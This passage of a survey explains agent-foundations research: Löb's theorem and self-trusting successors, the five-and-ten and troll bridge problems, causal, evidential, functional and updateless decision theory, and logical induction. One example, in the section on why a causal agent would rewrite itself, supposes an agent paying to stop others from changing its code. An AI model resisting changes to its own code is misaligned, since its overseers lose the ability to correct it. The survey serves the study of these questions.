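An agent that used P could reason about its own beliefs without proving its theory sound. However, the proof shows only that P exists, not how to compute it. In 2016, logical induction provided a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences.

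The procrastination paradox defeats this proposal too. Fallenstein and Soares report that it applies in almost the same form as it does to proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler version with reflective oracles, which were developed from Christiano's logic. Let Bᵢ mean "agent i or a later agent presses the button". Agent i must press the button if the probability of Bᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, and otherwise may wait. Suppose the probability of some Bᵢ is less than 1. The probability of Bᵢ₊₁ is no higher, so agent i must press the button. That makes Bᵢ certain, a contradiction. Every Bᵢ must therefore have probability 1, so every agent may wait, and the oracle's rules allow them all to do so.

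### Logics that drop one of Löb's conditions

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief break down when agents can consider self-referential sentences. Most of these logics include positive introspection, the principle that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. This principle corresponds to fact (c) in the proof of Löb's theorem. The paper's two new logics drop it for both knowledge and belief, so the proof no longer works.

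In the first of these logics, an agent may believe φ only if it considers it possible that it knows φ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* notes that a stronger rule, under which the agent believes that it knows everything it believes, would bring back positive introspection for belief, and Löb's theorem with it. Both logics keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, which is line 3 with "knows" in place of "proves".

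But dropping positive introspection is not enough, because a contradiction can be derived without it. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D. This is D itself, so D is a theorem. In both logics agents know every theorem, so the agent knows D, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a paradox of this kind in 1960.

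This argument does not apply to the rules for belief, because beliefs can be false. But for the same reason, a parent cannot use these rules to conclude that φ is true from its successor's belief in φ.

### What the authors left open

Fallenstein and Soares call a fully satisfying solution an open problem. They could not extend their method to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, because the machine cannot prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine's present program might accept a faulty proof that happened to recommend the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than making no change, which its target theorem requires.

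For reflective oracles, Fallenstein suggested considering only goals on which sufficiently late actions have little effect, and trying to prove that agents with such goals choose well. The post on the paradox leaves to future work both this proof and whether a solution for oracles would also work for Christiano's logic.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions, like Weaver's, depend on unusual theories or on numbers with no definite value. Weaver thought this was probably unavoidable unless somebody changed the problem "in some fundamental way".

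## What would happen if a program did something it will not do

An agent deciding whether to build a successor has to compare building it with its other options. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will take only one of them, and Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory theory of what "would happen" if it took another. Unlimited computing power makes the question harder, because an agent that knows its own code may be able to prove which action it will take.

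### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its world. Demski and Garrabrant write out both programs. The world, U, pays 5 if the agent, A, outputs 5, and pays 10 if A outputs 10. The agent works as follows:

1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5, U pays x, and if A outputs 10, U pays y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
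2. If the search finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

Since $10 is more than $5, one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. In fact, an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5. Let S be the sentence "if A outputs 5, U pays 5, and if A outputs 10, U pays 0". The agent's own theory can carry out this argument:

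1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The search then succeeds, so A outputs 5.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A does not output 10. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true, so "if A outputs 10, U pays 0" is true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

S is true, so the theory has not made a mistake. But the second half of S is true only because A never outputs 10, so it does not show what the agent would have received for outputting 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

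More computing power does not help, because a longer search is more likely to find the spurious proof. An agent with a short time limit might miss the proof and take the $10 by default, but one with a halting oracle would certainly take the $5.

Changing the search does not reliably help either. An agent that looked for a reason to take the $10 would take it, but only because the same circular argument would then favour that action. The agent could instead accept any proof about both actions and look for the shortest first. This works here because it is very easy to prove directly what U pays. In a world that is harder to predict, the direct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

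Probabilities cause a similar problem. To calculate the probability of an outcome given an action, the agent divides by the probability of the action, which is zero if the agent is certain it won't take that action. If the agent has a little doubt about its hardware, the action's probability is no longer zero, but the results still aren't sensible. Suppose an agent would take the right-hand path instead of the left only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will then associate the right-hand path with all the other effects of the damage, and avoid it for that reason.

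The agent could also try each action at random now and then, and learn from the results. But this only shows what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but the interviewer would not hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy.

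### The chicken rule and the troll bridge

One repair, the chicken rule, has the agent first check whether its theory proves that it will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action at once. If the theory is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because the theory could then also prove that the agent takes the action.

The rule blocks the argument for taking $5 at step 2. To conclude that A outputs 5, the theory must now prove that the rule does not make A output 10, which requires proving that "A does not output 10" has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that even one sentence has no proof would prove the theory consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

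*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a program with a similar safeguard. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a policy such that PA proves "if the agent follows this policy, this outcome results", and it returns the first it finds. It needs a halting oracle to check whether each proof exists. A spurious proof would depend on PA proving that the program will not return the policy. If the program did return it, PA would have proved something false.

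This safeguard covers only the program's own choices. Suppose someone uses the program to find the best option for a much simpler program that always outputs "low". PA proves that the simpler program never outputs "medium", so it also proves that if the simpler program outputs "medium", the best outcome follows, even if that outcome requires "high".

Sam Eisenstat found a case, the troll bridge, in which the chicken rule itself leads to a strange conclusion. A troll will blow up a bridge if an agent crosses it and PA, the theory in which the agent reasons, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0. The agent crosses if PA proves that it will not, as the chicken rule requires. Otherwise it crosses only if PA proves that crossing is worth 10. Let K be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can carry out this argument:

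1. Suppose that K has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. Since the agent crosses, PA proves either that it will not cross or that crossing is worth 10.
3. If PA proves that crossing is worth 10, then together with K it proves that the agent will not cross, since crossing cannot be worth both 10 and −10.
4. So in either case PA proves that the agent will not cross. PA can also prove that the chicken rule then makes it cross, so PA is inconsistent.
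5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if K has a proof, K is true. By Löb's theorem, K has a proof.

The agent does not cross, although the bridge is safe if PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe. This decision is defensible, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that the bridge is safe, but its reasoning is harder to defend because it is certain the bridge would explode when it should only be unsure. In a version with probabilities, the decision is plainly wrong too. The agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would leave it only a millionth of a point worse off, because it treats crossing as proof that its own reasoning has failed.

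### Four decision theories

Philosophers argued about how to evaluate untaken actions long before anyone studied agents with access to their own code. Under the main theories, an agent should maximise expected utility, but each theory constructs the hypothetical world for an action differently. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), evidential decision theory changes the agent's picture of the world the most, causal decision theory changes it the least, and functional decision theory falls in between.

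E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome under some assumption, x is what the agent has observed, and a is an action.

- Evidential decision theory (EDT), the rule behind joint AIXI, picks the action with the highest E(V | x, a), which is the action that would be the best news.
- Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action with the highest E(V | x, do(a)). Here "do" means changing the action and whatever it causes, while leaving everything else as it was.
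- Functional decision theory (FDT) picks the action with the highest E(V | do(F(x) = a)), where F is the agent's own decision procedure. The agent imagines a different output from F, and changes everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, picks what the agent would have wanted to commit to, judged by its beliefs before it observed x.

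*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the kind of dependence FDT needs with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but anyone who imagines one working calculator giving a different sum should imagine the other doing so too. Similarly, an agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it both result from the same calculation.

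### Newcomb's problem and the copy

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put in the million if it predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and has left that box empty otherwise.

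For a causal agent, the contents are already fixed. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth p · $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p · $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better for every p. An evidential or functional agent calculates

one box: 0.99 · $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 · $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

and takes one. UDT gives the same answer. Since the predictor usually foresees what each agent will do, these are also the average amounts that agents who take one box and agents who take both go home with.

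The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure. Two identical deterministic programs must each cooperate or defect, without communicating. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If one defects alone, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent assumes some fixed probability p that its copy cooperates. It values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. Evidential, functional and updateless agents consider only the cases in which both programs do the same thing, so they cooperate and get 2.

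Cooperating can be the better choice even if the copy is imperfect. If the other player matches the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, cooperating brings an average of 0.9 · 2 = 1.8, and defecting brings 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2.

EDT does well in both problems but badly in others. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and functional agents smoke, since the lesion does not depend on their decision.

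Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion would first produce an urge, or "tickle", so once an agent has noticed the urge, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses this tickle defence to argue that most supposed everyday versions of Newcomb's problem aren't really versions of it. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an evidential agent that reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers have continued to work on the subject, including Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear (2026) in *Tickles, iteration, and habits*.

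Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that they think the tickle defence cannot handle. An agent believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this. An evidential agent that receives the message pays, because refusing would mean the scandal is real. Its average loss is 0.996 · $100 million + 0.004 · $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that always refuses loses only $0.6 million on average, because paying could never have prevented the scandal.

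### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) can foresee that CDT will lead to a worse payoff. Suppose it knows that someone is about to copy it and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it keeps CDT, it will get a payoff of 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. The agent abandons CDT because the rewrite will cause the copy to cooperate. An agent still using CDT after the copy is made will refuse to make the same change, because it can no longer affect what the copy does.

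Soares and Fallenstein argue that if programmers started with CDT and let the agent correct itself, it would correct only part of the problem. A CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday takes account of predictions that its new code will influence. It still treats a prediction based on last week's code as a fixed fact, so anyone who holds the old code can exploit it.

Suppose a researcher who has an agent's old code can plant a virus that will cost them $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will plant it only if confident that the agent will pay, so an agent certain to refuse would never face the demand. But a causal agent assumes that its present choice does not affect the researcher's prediction. If the virus arrives, paying saves the agent $50 million, so it wants to remain willing to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even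 spend $49 million to stop someone from changing its code to make it refuse.

An agent that gets better at maximising expected utility will therefore not necessarily find a better way of imagining its options, because it judges each proposed change using the method it already has.

### Counterfactual mugging

EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem and the copy, but they disagree when the agent learns something before it acts. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses counterfactual mugging as an example. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows the rules, and the coin has landed heads.

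Causal and evidential agents refuse, since paying now loses $10 and gains nothing. An updateless agent judges the policy of paying by its beliefs before the flip:

½ · (−$10) + ½ · $100 = $45.

The policy of refusing is worth $0, so the updateless agent pays. A functional agent also pays if it follows the formula above, which uses the observation only to specify which output of F to vary, not to rule out tails.

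Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game in which nobody has to predict perfectly. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half each time and she loses only 25 cents. To keep high cards secret, she has to hide low cards too, even though she would lose nothing by showing them.

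Dai's first version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, chooses a separate response to each observation o:

π*(o) = argmax(a) E(u | π*(o) = a).

Here u is utility, π* is the agent's own policy, and E uses the agent's beliefs before any observation. Suppose an agent is asked to press a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and is then asked again and told that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If the agent assigns probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, the expected value of pressing green is 10q dollars and that of pressing red is 5(1 − q) dollars. When q is below one third, the agent presses red, so it can press red both times and get $5 instead of $10.

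UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = argmax(π) E(u | π* = π).

It compares all four combinations of buttons and selects green both times. This requires the agent to choose its response to every possible observation in advance. Demski and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a powerful agent, which has to do new thinking in new situations. They use both versions to study when an agent would choose to keep its own decision rule. Demski and Garrabrant add that an earlier self cannot plan for possibilities it has not thought of.

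### Which other computations change?

An agent that uses FDT must know what else would be different if its decision procedure gave another output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing this, much as an agent that uses causal decision theory needs a graph of causes. There is an established method, due mainly to Judea Pearl, for inferring causes from observation and experiment, but no comparable method for inferring logical connections. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory.

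Exact copies of the agent are the easy case. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether another player still counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or does the same thing only 98 per cent of the time. Some programs may behave like the agent without referring to it. Searching for proofs could in principle find all these connections, since the world can be treated as one program that contains the agent. But the five-and-ten problem shows that what follows logically from a false statement about the agent is not the same as what would have happened if the statement had been true.

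The agent also can't avoid the issue by imagining that it runs a different program. In Newcomb's problem, it would have to imagine the predictor predicting that other program's choice as well. To do that, it would need to know which parts of the world count as predictions of its own program, which was the original question.

A satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals would have to distinguish cases that look logically similar. When the agent imagines making a different choice, the prediction in Newcomb's problem should change, but the consistency of PA in the troll bridge problem should not. Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that no counterfactuals are objectively correct and that agents invent them. Even so, people do take the $10, and nobody has explained how in a way that could be programmed.

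Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if a conjecture were true or false, even though one of the two possibilities is probably contradictory. This is good reason to think useful approximations exist, but it doesn't provide the graph FDT requires.

### What philosophers object to

The lack of a rule for finding copies is also one of the main objections to FDT. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It computes the same function as ours if people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, but a different function if they use it as we do. It seems odd for an agent's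 best choice to depend on such conventions.

MacAskill also objects to what FDT recommends. In one example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right box, and would have put no bomb there after predicting the left. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. An FDT agent takes the left box. As a policy, this saves $100 almost every time and carries a tiny risk of death, but an agent that can see the bomb knows that taking the left box will kill it.

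The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explains why functional decision theory (FDT) has struggled to gain acceptance among academic philosophers and why it seems wrong. In one of his examples, a person is sure that having children would make life miserable, but the person's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, this person might never have existed. FDT therefore recommends having them, and people who follow it lead worse lives than people who follow causal decision theory.

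*A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* calls several of Schwarz's claims unfair or wrong, and one commenter agreed with the conclusion about having children. Yudkowsky and Soares defend similar recommendations by pointing to an inconsistency in people's intuitions. Suppose a driver will rescue a traveller dying in the desert only if the driver expects the traveller to pay $1,000 after they reach the city. Many people think the traveller should pay, even though the rescue is already over. Yet many of them would take both boxes in a problem with the same structure, a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see the million dollars.

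By contrast, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that the theory is too vague to recommend anything definite and that, where it does, its advice is very implausible. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating such theories as accounts of which commitments to make. This would explain much of the disagreement, because even a causal agent would choose to take one box if asked to pick a policy before the predictor makes its prediction, but would take both if asked what to do after the boxes are filled.

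AI designers usually face the question about policies, because they write the program before anyone predicts its behaviour. For them, the bomb is a weaker objection than the lack of an account of when two computations count as the same.

Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) also defends taking one box, without giving up CDT. Spohn extends the causal agent's model to include how its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its actions, and argues that a causal agent with this model should take one box.

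### Bargaining between updateless agents

An updateless agent that refuses blackmail can discourage people from attempting it. Some writers have inferred that highly intelligent agents would all become updateless and so avoid damaging conflicts. Martín Soto, who worked on the subject with Demski, disagrees in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*.

Vladimir Slepnev's number game shows how an agent can end up with less than its opponent because it is better at predicting. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose a person plays against an updateless agent that can simulate people perfectly. The person reasons that the agent will predict any choice and adapt to it, and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so the person gets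 $9 and the agent gets $1.

The agent could avoid this by committing to demand more, whatever the person writes. But if both players do so, neither gets anything. Soto describes the same danger in the game of chicken, where each player can be aggressive or give way, and both get their worst outcome if both are aggressive. A player that always gives way to aggression encourages the other player to be aggressive. Each player therefore has a reason to commit to aggression before it learns anything that would make it give way. If each expects the other to give way, both commit and end up in conflict.

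Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self still has to decide how far later actions should depend on what the agent learns. More dependence helps the agent adapt to its opponent, but can also let the opponent exploit it. The right balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs, so two updateless agents with different beliefs may adopt incompatible policies. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* agrees that updateless agents can avoid crude commitments that ignore obvious possibilities, but argues that they still have an incentive to make their decisions depend less on each other's.

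One commenter suggested a compromise in which agents would be updateless about observations, such as a coin flip, but would always update on the results of their own calculations. These agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would lose money if Omega used an unknown digit of π instead of a coin, because working out the digit would remove their reason to pay. The commenter doubted that such cases were common. Soto replied that other agents might not accept the same restriction, especially if they had made commitments early on.

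Soto also does not expect greater intelligence to solve the problem automatically. A program that gets better at Go can beat a person more easily, but not an equally improved copy of itself. Smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to claim a larger share.

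## Probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent can be unsure of a digit of π much as it can be unsure of a coin flip, which is why Omega could use either. But an agent that knows a program can work out its output without observing anything, while it can't work out how a coin landed just by thinking. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. An agent that reasons about its own future decisions, or a successor's, can hardly avoid it.

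Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical statements that can be proved or disproved. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who follows the rule must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

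A faster computer would compute that digit, but no program on any computer can assign probability 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every sentence that PA disproves. To prove this, we can apply the diagonal argument against a machine that predicts every program to the sentence R, "the program assigns R a probability below one half".

A machine with a halting oracle could recognise all of PA's theorems. It still could not be right about every statement concerning itself and equally powerful machines, because a version of R about that machine is true exactly when the machine assigns it a probability below one half.

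### Coherence over complete theories

A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that settles every question its language can express. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman described what ideal probabilities for sentences would look like. They come from a probability distribution over all the complete theories that contain the chosen axioms, such as PA's, and the probability of φ is the total for the theories that contain φ. This amounts to three conditions, known as coherence:

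- If the axioms prove φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If the axioms disprove φ, then P(φ) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Coherent probabilities allow uncertainty about sentences that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor disproves, but not about digits of π. A limited reasoner can at best approach coherence as it thinks for longer.

Gaifman also proposed that a reasoner should approach certainty in a true general statement as it checks more and more cases. In 2013 Hutter and three co-authors defined a prior, meaning a set of starting probabilities, that is coherent, meets this condition, and rules out a statement only if it can be disproved. A theorem that Will Sawin and Demski proved at a workshop in July 2013 implies that no computable process can even approximate this prior. MIRI made the theorem public in *New report* (2014).

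Suppose a program revises its probabilities every day, and they settle to coherent values. Suppose it also approaches certainty about every true statement of the form "for every x, this check succeeds". Sawin and Demski showed that it must then, in the long run, assign very low probabilities to some true statements of the form "for every x there is a y". A self-referential sentence, S, shows why: "However long one waits, the program will on some later day assign S a probability below 1 per cent."

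1. Suppose that S is false. Then from some day k onwards, the program always assigns S at least 1 per cent.
2. "From day k onwards, the program always assigns S at least 1 per cent" is then a true statement about every later day, so its probability approaches 1.
3. That statement implies that S is false, so the probability of S approaches 0.
4. This contradicts line 1, so S is true.
5. The probability of S therefore keeps falling below 1 per cent, and must settle at 1 per cent or less.

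The same argument works for any percentage above zero. A reasoner that fully met Gaifman's further condition would become certain of S, because a program can confirm that each case of S is true.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find a similar conflict between two demands made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He wanted any logic of scientific reasoning to have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and probabilities that are accessible, ideally computable. In a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define truth, which Tarski proved impossible. So no finite tower of ever stronger halting oracles could compute them. The most natural weaker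 framework, which relies on provability instead of truth, allows probabilities that a formula can define but none that a program can compute.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability and gave up Gaifman's further condition. They wanted probabilities that become reasonable long before proofs arrive, because a program can eventually be right about theorems just by assigning 0 to everything and changing a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents their method as one answer to logical uncertainty, and contrasts it with agents that can only check whether a proof can be found within a time limit.

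The method, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. The definition has four ingredients:

- A deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The market sets a price Pₙ(φ) for each sentence φ on each day n.
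- A trader is a program that decides how many shares to buy or sell on day n. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price can change an order only slightly.
- A plausible world on day n labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything published so far true.

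A trader's cash and shares have a total value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all plausible worlds, this value cannot fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader's possible loss grows until the deductive process publishes the theorem. From then on every share is certainly worth $1, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

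A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, a trader might buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world once "φ or ψ" is published. Traders therefore push prices towards consistency even if they do not know which sentences are true.

### How the algorithm sets prices

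Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm. On day n it works roughly as follows:

1. Take the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and cuts off any program that exceeds its limit.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole number of dollars b, and scale down the copy's orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
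3. Add all these orders together, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). If any single trader exploits the market, this combined trader does too, because with these weights all the other copies together can never lose more than $2.
4. Search for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The combined trader gains less than $1 in total over all days, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1. It therefore does not exploit the market, so no trader on the list does.

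Step 4 works only if suitable prices exist. The proof that they do uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders depend continuously on prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries sets of fractional prices until it finds one that is close enough.

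With one sentence and two traders, it is easy to calculate the price at which their orders cancel. Suppose that at a price of p dollars the first trader wants to buy 0.6 − p shares and the second wants to buy 2(0.9 − p), where a negative number means selling. At 80 cents, the first sells 0.2 shares and the second buys 0.2.

### Pricing distant digits of π

Let sentence n be "the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full. The sentences are easy to state, but the deductive process takes far longer than n days to settle the nth one.

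Suppose the price of sentence n on day n keeps returning to 6 cents. A trader could buy one share each time this happens, provided it never holds more than one share in digits that are still unknown. If one digit in ten is a 7, a thousand purchases cost $60 and pay about $100. The trader's profit grows without limit while its possible loss stays bounded, so it exploits the market. If the price kept returning to 14 cents, a trader could similarly profit by selling. In a logical inductor, the price of sentence n on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. Much later, when the deductive process reaches that digit, the price moves to $1 or $0.

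This assumes that no efficient method, including one that uses the market's own prices, can select digits among which 7 appears unusually often or rarely. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would come to reflect it.

Similar arguments apply to other patterns. If a polynomial-time program can write out a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long its proof is. If PA proves for each input that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs add up to about $1 long before anyone could run the program.

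For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor also assigns a probability approaching 1 to the statement that PA has no contradiction with a proof shorter than f(n) symbols. But if PA is consistent, the probability of the general statement "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Logical induction therefore does not satisfy Gaifman's further condition, because the probability that any particular search for a contradiction fails approaches 1, but the probability that all of them fail does not.

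### Sentences about its own prices

Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, χₙ is true and traders should buy it; otherwise, χₙ is false and they should sell. A stable price exists because traders' orders must change continuously with the price. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents as n grows, and ends up so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on.

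A logical inductor can have accurate beliefs about its own prices, except for errors that shrink over time. Christiano's probabilistic logic avoided paradox by allowing a similar imprecision.

The inductor's present prices also agree with what it expects of its later ones. It never settles into assigning a series of statements low probabilities while expecting to assign them high ones tomorrow. Roughly, if P gives the present probabilities and P′ those on some later day, then

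P(φ | P′(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "is at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing". If the inductor assumes that it will later consider φ more than 95 per cent likely, it considers φ at least about 95 per cent likely now.

This is a probabilistic counterpart of line 3 of the parent's argument, "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G". It needs an exception for paradoxes. Let φ be "the later probability of φ is below one half". If the later probability is at least one half, φ is false, so the inductor should not accept its later probability for φ. The exact theorem allows for this by phasing in the condition P′(φ) > p instead of switching it on at p. The theorem covers only the inductor's own later probabilities, not those of a successor with a different design, though some results on tiling use logical inductors.

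### What happens before the long run

These guarantees all concern the long run. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, or on each of the first billion days, it would still meet the definition of a logical inductor. Early prices can also be inconsistent with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which, on day 17, the price of "φ and ψ" is 12 cents and the price of ψ is 1 cent. Dividing the first by the second would give φ a probability of 1,200 per cent given ψ, but their definition caps it at 100.

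There is also no general way to calculate how long it will take for a theorem's price to get close to $1. If a program could compute such a deadline for any given theorem, another program could use the deadlines to decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve, and gives no useful estimates of how much computation particular tasks need. The algorithm also cannot concentrate on one question. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a partial solution and compare it with Solomonoff induction, which is also valuable mainly as a standard.

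A more traditional approach is to start with a prior over sentences and update on each new proof as if it were an observation. But someone who chooses which proofs to reveal can manipulate such a reasoner without saying anything false. Suppose φ has probability one half, and ψ is a theorem that the reasoner has not recognised as one and gives probability one half whether or not φ is true. A proof of "if φ, then ψ" rules out the case where φ is true and ψ is false, which had probability one quarter, so the probability of φ falls to one third. With another such theorem χ, a proof of "if φ is false, then χ" raises it back to one half. The manipulator can continue for as long as they can find suitable theorems.

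*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Eisenstat, that limits this. The reasoner treats the sentences it learns as random draws, in which each sentence has a fixed chance of coming next unless earlier ones have already settled it. Until φ is settled, its probability cannot fall below the chance that φ comes next, or rise above one minus the chance that "not φ" comes next. These limits hold at every stage and for every order of proofs, whereas a logical inductor's guarantees allow any probabilities for a finite time. However, the limits do not by themselves ensure that the reasoner learns patterns such as the one-in-ten chance of each possible value for a distant digit of π.

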